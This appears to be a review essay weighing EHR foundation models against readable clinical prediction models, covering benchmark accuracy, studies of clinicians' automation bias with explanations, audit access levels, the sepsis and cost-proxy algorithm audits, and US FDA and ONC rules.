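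A foundation model had the highest AUROC on most of the 14 Columbia tasks and on five of the six MIMIC-IV tasks. The best one overall, MOTOR, learns by predicting the time until each of about 8,000 codes appears in a patient's record. Its average AUROC at Columbia was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best model using named features. The gap was wider with few labelled examples (0.69 versus 0.63), as expected from the argument for shared learning.

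Named features performed better for stroke and for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that a foundation model's training may not capture conditions that affect fewer than 1 percent of patients. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because coeliac disease appears to be about as rare as the leukaemia in these data, yet MOTOR reached 0.789 for it, compared with 0.581 for named features.

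An earlier version of the study, called FoMoH, lists the regressions and the boosted trees separately. The table gives the best AUROC from each kind of model for each of seven diseases.

| Disease | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.723 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.533 | 0.779 | 0.782 |
| Fatty liver disease | 0.564 | 0.684 | 0.728 |
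| Osteoporosis | 0.581 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.630 | 0.715 | 0.807 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.877 |
| Lupus | 0.437 | 0.697 | 0.817 |

On average, boosted trees scored 0.05 below the best foundation model, and logistic regression scored 0.15 below the trees. The first gap is slightly inflated because it compares the best of six foundation models with the best of two sets of trees.

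The second gap is large, but it is weak evidence against readable models because the regressions were poor. The lupus regression's AUROC of 0.437 is worse than guessing. The pancreatic cancer regression barely beat chance, although a regression reached 0.856 on EHRSHOT's version of that task. A regression on a huge number of raw features can do this badly, but a developer who chose and grouped the features would probably get much better results.

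The same caution applies to six further tasks on which Pang and colleagues compared logistic regression with foundation models at Columbia. The regression scored 0.029 to 0.090 below the best of them. For stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, it scored 0.705 and CEHR-XGPT scored 0.783. But the regression used raw counts and a software library's default settings, while the team tuned CEHR-XGPT for each task.

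A poor choice of inputs can also make an encoder less accurate. In the earlier version of the study by Jeanselme and colleagues, removing laboratory values from one foundation model's inputs raised its AUROC for death in hospital from 0.847 to 0.900. The team suspects that the laboratory values left less room for other information in a fixed-length vector.

### Predicting cancer three years ahead

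Park and colleagues tested whether foundation models could give earlier warning of cancer. They used data from All of Us, a US research programme that combines health records with genetic data and surveys. They compared the predictions of MOTOR and CEHR-GPT, which is closely related to CEHR-XGPT, with those of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that used diagnoses, drugs, procedures and demographics. A prediction "three years ahead" uses only data from at least three years before the diagnosis.

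| AUROC | XGBoost, 1 year ahead | XGBoost, 3 years | CEHR-GPT, 3 years | MOTOR, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.901 |
| Prostate | 0.945 | 0.942 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Colorectal | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.878 |
| Lung | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.869 |
| Ovarian | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Pancreatic | 0.749 | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Liver | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.933 |
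| Stomach | 0.685 | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

MOTOR's predictions three years ahead matched or beat XGBoost's predictions one year ahead, and its lead was statistically significant for five of the eight cancers. XGBoost's performance fell by at most 0.026 when it predicted three years ahead instead of one, so its one-year results were not much harder to beat than its three-year ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MOTOR gave doctors two extra years.

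MOTOR also had laboratory results and other observations that XGBoost lacked. CEHR-GPT had the same kinds of data as XGBoost, so comparing those two is a fairer test of the representation. CEHR-GPT predicted seven of the eight cancers better than XGBoost three years ahead, with a lead of 0.064 for pancreatic cancer. This is good evidence that encoders can find predictive patterns that boosted trees miss in the same data.

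The absolute figures are less reliable. The team used one comparison group for every cancer, so the group for prostate cancer included women, and a model could score well partly by identifying men. For breast cancer, the most influential inputs to a simpler XGBoost model included codes for early, non-invasive breast cancer and for a missing breast, even three years before the recorded diagnosis. Because the inputs had names, the team could see that some of the patients counted as future cases had probably already had the disease.

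For pancreatic cancer, boosted trees (XGBoost) on named inputs were already much better than current ways of choosing whom to screen. Carriers of certain inherited mutations made up about 1 percent of participants, and pancreatic cancer was 4.7 times as common among them as in the whole group. It was 15.3 times as common among the 1 percent whom XGBoost ranked highest using diagnoses alone. Flagging that top 1 percent would catch about 15 percent of future cases, compared with about 5 percent from flagging the mutation carriers. But for colorectal cancer, XGBoost did no better than screening from age 45.

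### Named inputs and readable calculations

TabPFN produced four of the five wins for count-based models, and LightGBM produced the fifth. A person can't follow the calculation of either, although Gao and colleagues recommend count-based models partly because they are interpretable. TabPFN takes the whole training table and the new patient's data as input and returns a risk, without fitting separate weights or trees for each task.

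Replacing an encoder with named inputs seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, though naming a model's inputs does not by itself make its calculation readable. In the studies above, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain on most EHRSHOT tasks to an average loss of about 0.05 across FoMoH's seven diseases, with larger losses for a few. The rubrics of Demirel and colleagues also did better than CLMBR on average when a program turned them into named features for boosted trees.

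Replacing boosted trees with a calculation that people can follow may reduce accuracy substantially, depending on how the developer prepares the inputs. With raw codes, the loss ranged from zero for new diagnoses on EHRSHOT to about 0.15 in FoMoH. With a shorter list of well-chosen facts, the loss is usually small. The additive pneumonia model did as well as boosted trees, and the rule list for stroke scored only 0.018 below a random forest.

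None of these benchmarks tested an additive model, an optimised point score or an optimal small tree, so they can't show how the best readable models compare with the best encoders. Rudin would add that a single round of training underestimates the accuracy of readable models, because developers who can read a model find faults in it and improve the data. Feng and colleagues did this after finding that their brain injury model worked poorly at one of two hospitals. Defenders of encoders can reply that such work takes experts' time for every outcome, whereas one encoder can serve many.

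### What the AUROC leaves out

A higher AUROC doesn't always mean a more useful list of patients. For lupus, the language-model summaries in the study by Gao and colleagues had a higher AUROC than counts (0.837 versus 0.704), but counts did better on a measure that gives more weight to the share of flagged patients who are true cases (0.118 versus 0.093). A clinic that can only call in its 50 highest-risk patients might therefore do better with counts.

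Calibration can also favour the simpler model. When Jeanselme and colleagues trained on few labelled examples, MOTOR's predicted risks differed from observed frequencies by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the best model on named features. With many examples, both were off by about 1 point. MOTOR's advantage in ranking patients was largest with few examples, when its predicted risks were least reliable. A hospital could correct these risks using more recorded outcomes, but a hospital with few labelled examples has few outcomes to use.

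Foundation models performed more evenly across patient groups. Jeanselme and colleagues measured how much each model's performance varied by sex, race and how often patients used health care. The average gap was 0.06 for MOTOR and 0.14 for the best model that used named features. They advise caution because race was missing from most of the records.

A foundation model may lose its advantage when it moves to another hospital. Jeanselme and colleagues took a model trained on Stanford's records and used it at Columbia, fitting only the final regression to local data. It consistently did worse than a model of the same design trained at Columbia, and worse than the models that used named features. Differences in how the hospitals record care may be one reason, since the average patient had events on 118 days a year in the Columbia data and 29 in the Stanford data. CEHR-XGPT transferred more successfully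 from Columbia to Stanford, after Pang and colleagues added over 5,000 Stanford codes to its vocabulary and retrained all its weights. Jeanselme and colleagues did not test how well a regression trained at Stanford would transfer to Columbia, so their experiment doesn't show that readable models transfer better.

These studies also provide little evidence about drift, the loss of accuracy as medicine and record-keeping change. Jeanselme and colleagues divided their data by patient instead of by date, so the test and training patients came from the same years, but a hospital would use the model on patients from later years.

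The claim that using readable models leads to more deaths requires evidence that better predictions lead to better care. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023), a review of more than 80 models, concludes that the usual tests provide little evidence that these models benefit a health system. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone lived longer, and they warn that screening more people can lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to give some clinicians the encoder's predictions and others those of a well-built readable model, then compare their patients' outcomes.

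## Whether readable models help clinicians catch errors

If readable and opaque models predict about equally well, the main reason to prefer a readable one is that a clinician who can follow its calculation will notice when it is wrong. This is an empirical claim about people, and it could be false because a doctor may not look at the calculation, may not recognise a bad reason in it, or may recognise one and follow the prediction anyway.

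### Trust and correct reliance

Many studies ask clinicians whether an explanation made them trust a model more. But trust is an attitude, and it doesn't fully determine how much a prediction changes someone's decision, which is called reliance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) sort decisions into three kinds:

- Appropriate reliance: the person relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were, or ignored it when it was less accurate.
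- Under-reliance: the person ignored the model when it was more accurate.
- Over-reliance: the person relied on the model when it was less accurate.

Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on machines automation bias.

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. Without an explanation, a doctor follows 70 of the 80 right predictions and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. With an explanation, she follows 78 right ones and 19 wrong ones. She now makes 79 appropriate decisions instead of 75, but catches one error instead of five. To test the critics' claim, researchers therefore have to count doctors' decisions about wrong predictions separately.

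Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The participants worked first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations that showed similar parts of earlier images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the predictions and to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second improvement could easily be due to chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8 to 69.2 percent, which was not significant either.

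Participants varied widely around these averages. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Nothing the team knew about them beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the most careful test of readability itself, reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 lay participants online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a regression that used two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and the same rounded predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

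The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model did not use the number of bedrooms. To see whether people would notice a serious error, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,516,000. Anyone who could see the weights could work out that the bathrooms alone contributed $1,050,000.

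In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions (an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics). But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box (a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations). Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

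On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights of either model stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, by about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly $37,000. The effect is small, but it is the opposite of what critics of opaque models would predict. When the team repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, the difference was about 0.34 standard deviations. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price in either experiment.

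The team suspected information overload: people busy with the weights overlooked the strange layout. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary flats. To test the overload explanation, the team showed 800 new participants the two-feature model and gave half of them a red warning that certain flats had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

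| Disadvantage of seeing the weights, in standard deviations | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 square feet | 0.35 | 0.17 (not significant) |

These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it. The warning also included an instruction to take the layout into account, which could have corrected the error whatever its cause. In another experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat before they saw the model, and seeing its weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected its errors.

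Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts, or people working in medicine, might behave differently. Their experiments also involved a different type of error from the one in the pneumonia model. A weight of $350,000 per bathroom looks reasonable and fails only for unusual flats, so a person has to notice that the flat is odd. In the pneumonia model, the weight itself, which made asthma protective, looked wrong to anyone with medical training. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about whether clinicians would catch errors for unusual patients than about whether they would notice implausible weights.

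### Heat maps and a biased model

Clinicians also struggle to catch errors in their own field. In a randomised study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each assessed two patients without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model the team had deliberately biased. Half also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced the model.

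Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent.

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study can't rule out a modest benefit, but the heat maps did not solve the problem.

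According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

This is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a faulty opaque model, but weaker evidence against readable models. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to work out that the model is using the patient's age. Jabbour's team did not test a point score, which would list "aged 80 or over" next to its points and so be much easier to question.

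Other imaging studies report more favourable results for explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions reported better diagnostic performance. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent with example-based explanations. In another, it rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with AI assistance that included explanations, but some or all of that gain may have come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. An average improvement can also occur even when doctors fail to catch errors, as with the doctor who caught only one.

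The benefits and risks of explanations may also depend on the user's expertise, as they did in the skin disease research described in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

### Experiments with health records

Fewer studies have used tabular data, the kind in this dispute. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found only three studies of explanations for such data. All three reported a positive relationship between explanations and trust, but the researchers in two of them warned that explanations could lead to too much or too little trust.

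*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Doctors who saw an AI system's suggested doses changed the amount of fluid by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no suggestion. When the system also listed the most important inputs, the change was 85 millilitres an hour, so the explanation had no detectable influence beyond that of the suggestion. Since nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, the experiment can't show whether the doctors were right to follow the advice.

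Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict whether they followed the advice that came with them. But in the ultrasound experiment, which had only ten participants, people who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. Surveys of which explanations clinicians like are therefore an unreliable substitute for measuring their decisions.

The closest recent comparison of a readable model with an opaque one comes from a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gave ten clinicians the details of patients with COVID-19 and predictions of whether each patient needed to stay in hospital. For every patient, the clinicians saw a Bayesian network and two post-hoc explanations of a boosted-tree model: a SHAP chart and a small decision tree.

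Each clinician assessed ten patients, whom the team had chosen so that five of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians still agreed with 86 percent of the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72 percent.

In this study, a prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of these cases were probably borderline, so a clinician could reasonably have agreed with the model, and the automation bias may be less severe than it looks. The clinicians saw all three displays before they answered, so the study can't show whether the Bayesian network helped them catch more errors than the other two.

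The clinicians rated the Bayesian network the least helpful of the three and the hardest to understand, and most often preferred SHAP. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the training they gave may have been inadequate. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart, 20 to 30 seconds on the network and over 30 seconds on the tree. Both accepted 90 percent of the predictions. A model that is transparent in principle can therefore be harder for a busy doctor to use than a simple chart about an opaque one.

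Two studies from 2026 leave it unclear whether readable models help clinicians catch errors. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and doctors three kinds of explanation for a neural network that predicts whether hospital patients will deteriorate. All three increased trust and reported understanding, and attribution did so most. But the model rated the patients in all five cases as high risk, and an expert had confirmed that they seemed so. Because there was no clear error to catch, the study can't distinguish justified trust from automation bias. Harrison, Gao and Ma (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians. This system combines interpretable risk predictions from health records with interactive charts and a language model's diagnostic recommendations, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of readability.

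### Reading a model before anyone uses it

Defenders of readable models can reply that the benefit comes before a model reaches the bedside, when a developer or hospital committee has hours to study it and can remove a fault before it affects any patient. The flat-pricing experiments support this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the flat with three bathrooms by looking at the weights to see where the model would fail, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

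Doctors seem able to read such models. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) showed 12 doctors eight graphs from an additive model that predicts death in intensive care. The doctors judged 83 percent of yes-or-no statements about the graphs correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

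However, they hardly agreed on which graphs to remove, scoring 0.01 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge. The graphs a committee removes may therefore depend heavily on who is on it.

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project at the same German hospital. Two senior doctors and the model's developer reviewed all 85 terms of an additive model that predicts return to intensive care within three days. In four hours, they found problems with 33 terms and removed 18.

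The team's best catch came from the graphs for a blood-clotting test, which showed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The patterns the model had learned from earlier patients no longer applied, so the team removed all five curves that used the test. A doctor looking at one patient's prediction would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

The model was about as accurate after the review, with an AUROC of 0.680 compared with 0.681 for a version with all 80 single-input curves and none of the five two-input terms. But the team removed ten of the 18 terms at least partly because they couldn't interpret them, which doesn't mean the terms were wrong. The reviewers also noticed that they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they trusted the model more when a curve was hard to understand, so committees can have automation bias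 too. Nobody had planted known faults in the model, so we can't tell how many real ones the reviewers missed.

### Displays that make errors easier to notice

A better display might also improve the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the prediction, and hiding the model's weights until users ask to see them. A hospital could do all three with either a readable or an opaque model.

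Each of these approaches has a drawback. In the experiment with the red warning, the researchers already knew which flats the model would get wrong. A hospital would need software to find unusual patients, and the model's predictions for many of them would be correct. If the warnings were frequent, staff might start to ignore them. Asking doctors for their own estimate first takes time, which is scarce on a ward. If the calculation is hidden until a doctor opens it, a doctor who doesn't suspect an error has little reason to look.

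A short point score has an advantage here because it contains few numbers. But in the apartment-pricing experiments, showing people a model's weights made them worse at correcting a large error, even when there were only two weights.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare how often clinicians reject wrong predictions from a readable model and from an encoder. It would use real health records and assign each clinician at random to one of three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with an attribution chart for the encoder, or the prediction with the readable model's full calculation. Researchers could keep the predictions the same across displays by choosing patients to whom both models give nearly equal risks. Each clinician would make a decision before seeing the prediction and again afterwards.

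Most of the predictions should be correct, as they would be on a ward. The wrong ones should include several types of error, because readability may help with some more than others:

- A wrong input, such as a heart failure code that a heart scan in the record contradicts.
- A misleading pattern, such as a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma, which both models learned from the same data.
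- A missing fact, such as the recent death of the person who cared for the patient at home.

The main results would be the share of wrong predictions that clinicians reject, the share of correct ones they accept, and the time they take. Suppose clinicians reject 30 percent of wrong predictions without a readable model, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 40 percent. They would need about 360 decisions about wrong predictions in each group. If each clinician made six such decisions, the researchers would need roughly 90 clinicians per group, allowing for some similarity between one person's answers. This is far more than in the Pavia study, but it is feasible, since Jabbour's study had 457 participants.

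The experiment should also test how well people can correct each model before it is used. Separate teams of clinicians and developers would have a day to look for misleading patterns in each model, and the team with the encoder could use attribution, sparse autoencoders and any experiments it chose. Researchers would count the faults each team found and the sound parts it wrongly removed, then give the corrected models to new clinicians. If teams removed the asthma pattern from the readable model more often than from the encoder, patients could benefit from readability even if the doctors treating them never inspected the model's weights.

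## What auditors can check, with and without access to the model

Few auditors get the day alone with a model that the teams in this experiment would have. The vendor may keep the weights secret, so an auditor sees only the predicted risks and the patients' later outcomes. Critics of learned representations consider this too little and want a model that auditors can read. Defenders reply that auditors should judge a tool by its behaviour, which they can measure from inputs, outputs and outcomes.

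Whether auditors need access to the model depends largely on whether the recorded outcomes reveal the fault. If a tool misses most cases of sepsis, anyone with its scores and the patients' records can show this. But a test on past patients would not have revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only run the system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the network's internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. For a clinical prediction model, it also matters whether the auditor has patients' outcomes and whether a person can read the model.

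| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How many patients the tool flags, and how a score changes when one fact in a record changes | Whether the scores are right |
| Patient data and outcomes as well | Accuracy, calibration and missed cases in each group of patients | Why the model fails for a group, and any harm that the recorded outcomes hide |
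| Code and weights as well | Which inputs drive a prediction, and whether patient vectors encode race | What most entries of a vector mean, and any faults in training data that the vendor withholds |
| A readable model | Whether each weight, question or arrow makes medical sense | Whether the model works, unless the auditor also has outcomes |

Outputs alone can reveal a lot if the auditor may run the tool on invented records. For a secret logistic regression, the auditor can even work out the weights. Let p₀ be the predicted risk for a record with no conditions, and p₁ the risk for the same record with heart failure added. The weight on heart failure is

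w = log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

In the invented readmission model, a 50-year-old has a risk of 4.7 percent without heart failure and 10.9 percent with it. The log-odds are −3.0 and −2.1, so the weight on heart failure is 0.9. An auditor who knows what the inputs are can recover a regression with ten of them in 11 runs.

This doesn't work for an encoder, because the effect of a heart failure code depends on the rest of the record. There are too many possible records to try, so auditors can test only the patterns they think of, and they might not have thought of asthma. An auditor who can run the model freely is therefore limited more by its complexity than by its secrecy.

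*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least black-box access. Black-box testing works on any type of model, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. An auditor can also run an AI system repeatedly, which would be much harder with a company's human recruiters. Broader access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. White-box access usually doesn't include the training data.

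Casper and colleagues agree that black-box tests are useful but conclude that the other two kinds of access allow far more scrutiny. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since finding no problems means little if the auditor could run only a few tests. Auditors who have an encoder's weights can apply attribution methods and sparse autoencoders, although the results need the same caution as when the developer uses these methods.

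### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used example of these algorithms. Judging by signs of uncontrolled illness, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

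According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. In a programme with 1,000 places, that would mean 465 Black patients instead of 177, so the algorithm was excluding about 62 percent of the Black patients who should have had a place.

The cause was that the algorithm's developers had used health care costs as a stand-in for illness, but the US health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care. Suppose two women are equally ill, but the first can't take time off work to see a doctor, so her care costs $6,000 a year while the second woman's costs $10,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still rank the first woman lower.

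An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions with actual costs might have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with a different outcome, illness. An audit based on outcomes can therefore catch this kind of fault, but only if someone questions the outcome the developer chose.

A readable model wouldn't necessarily have shown the problem sooner. Its weights could all have looked sensible, since heart failure and kidney disease do raise costs, and race might not have been an input. A sentence in the documentation saying that the score predicted costs would have been more useful, whatever type of model produced it. Auditors would still have needed data to find out how many patients were affected by the choice to predict costs.

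The same audit would work on a model that uses patient vectors, and so would the obvious remedy of retraining the downstream model to predict illness. However, comparing groups can't show why a particular patient received a low score. A patient refused a place might need that information to challenge the decision, and a short, readable model would provide it.

### Epic's sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model warned staff at hundreds of US hospitals about patients who might be developing sepsis. In 2021, a team led by Andrew Wong published an outside validation that compared the model's predictions with patients' outcomes. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the validation found an AUROC of 0.63, lower than earlier reports had suggested. The model identified 33 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12 percent of the patients it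 flagged had sepsis.

Without access to the model's weights, Wong's team could establish that the model missed 67 of every 100 patients with sepsis. It found the other 33 by flagging about 275 patients, of whom 242 didn't have sepsis.

But auditors can't tell from an AUROC of 0.63 what caused the problem. The model might have used poor inputs, or the hospital might have recorded the inputs differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this first version was a penalised regression with fixed weights. Critics of black boxes often recommend this type of model, although this one was proprietary.

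Publishing the weights might have revealed some faults. If the model gave a high weight to antibiotics, for example, a doctor could have pointed out that staff give them when they already suspect sepsis. But a model with sensible weights can still rank patients badly at a new hospital, so readers could not have learned from the weights alone that this one would miss two-thirds of cases.

Other audits of the first version had very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A single audit is a poor guide to how such a model will perform elsewhere.

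The result also depends on how the auditor counts, because the model updates each patient's score many times. Suppose a patient has one high score on day 2 of a hospital stay and develops sepsis on day 9. An auditor who uses each patient's highest score counts this as a success. An auditor who asks whether sepsis followed within a day of each score counts a false alarm on day 2 and a missed case on day 9. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences when the alarm goes off.

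Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an audit of this version across 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Regression with fixed weights | Boosted trees trained on local data |
| Could a person follow the calculation? | Probably, if Epic published it | Not in practice |
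| AUROC in outside tests | 0.47 to 0.83 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version of the model was harder to read but performed better than the first. It was also trained on local data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. It still raised many false alarms, and its performance varied considerably between hospitals. The audit recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to suppress unnecessary alerts.

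The same method would work for an EHR foundation model such as Curiosity once hospitals use it routinely, although each outcome would need its own audit.

### Records of overruled decisions

Auditors can also learn from how often people overrule a tool. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the project and published a second set in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62 percent of requests, and clinicians' review raised the figure to 84 percent. The clinicians therefore approved 58 percent of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38).

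This is strong evidence that patients needed the human review. But the figures can't show whether the AI had learned a bad pattern or was passing unclear cases to a person. They also don't cover requests that the AI wrongly approved. An auditor could investigate both issues with a sample of the original requests, and would need to examine the model only to find out which pattern it had learned.

### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

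US law gives developers a reason to make their tools easier to review. Software that meets the legal definition of a medical device comes under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2016, the law has exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria, which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, set out in a presentation for the agency:

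1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

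The fourth criterion comes close to what the critics want. The FDA's current guidance, reissued on January 29, 2026, recommends that developers meet it by stating the tool's purpose, identifying its inputs and explaining why those inputs are relevant. They should also describe the general method, training data and clinical validation results in plain language. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and gaps, such as missing test results. Developers may use another approach if it still allows independent review.

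A model that uses patient vectors could meet many of these recommendations. The guidance accepts AI as a general method, and the codes and test results that enter the encoder have clinical names. But CLMBR, for example, uses over 21,000 codes, and explaining the relevance of each would be impractical. A vector can also reflect when a test took place. The FDA expects well-accepted sources to support an input's relevance, and those sources may not support the relevance of the hour of a blood test.

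The reasons for an individual prediction are harder to provide. The guidance says that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient "will aid" a professional in understanding the recommendation. For a model that uses a patient vector, the developer could offer an attribution chart, but the doctor would be reviewing a summary that may be wrong for that patient. The developer might still persuade the FDA that the chart is enough for a decision that isn't urgent. The developer of a short regression would have a much stronger case, because the doctor can check the calculation itself. Describing the training data and validation in general terms would probably not be enough for either model, because the doctor has to review the basis of a particular recommendation.

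Readability doesn't guarantee an exemption, however. Faruq and Deoras list software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, partly because the doctor has too little time to review its reasons. A five-item point score that raised the same alarm would also be a device. Similarly, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker, provided that doctors can review its basis. If the same tool predicts events in the next 24 hours, it remains under the agency's oversight.

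The FDA bases this distinction on automation bias, which it says increases when decisions are urgent. That is reasonable, but the experiments with apartment prices suggest that people can overlook a model's errors even without an emergency. The exemption's four criteria require that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but they don't require evidence that doctors catch errors.

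If an opaque model fails the fourth criterion, its developer can still seek to market it as a device. The law therefore favours readable models for less urgent decisions but doesn't ban opaque ones.

### The end of the US disclosure rule

Another US rule requires developers of certified health record software to disclose information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme, which is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the rule's definition of a predictive tool, which covers technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training or example data". This includes both fitted regressions and models that use patient vectors.

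Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed in validation and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

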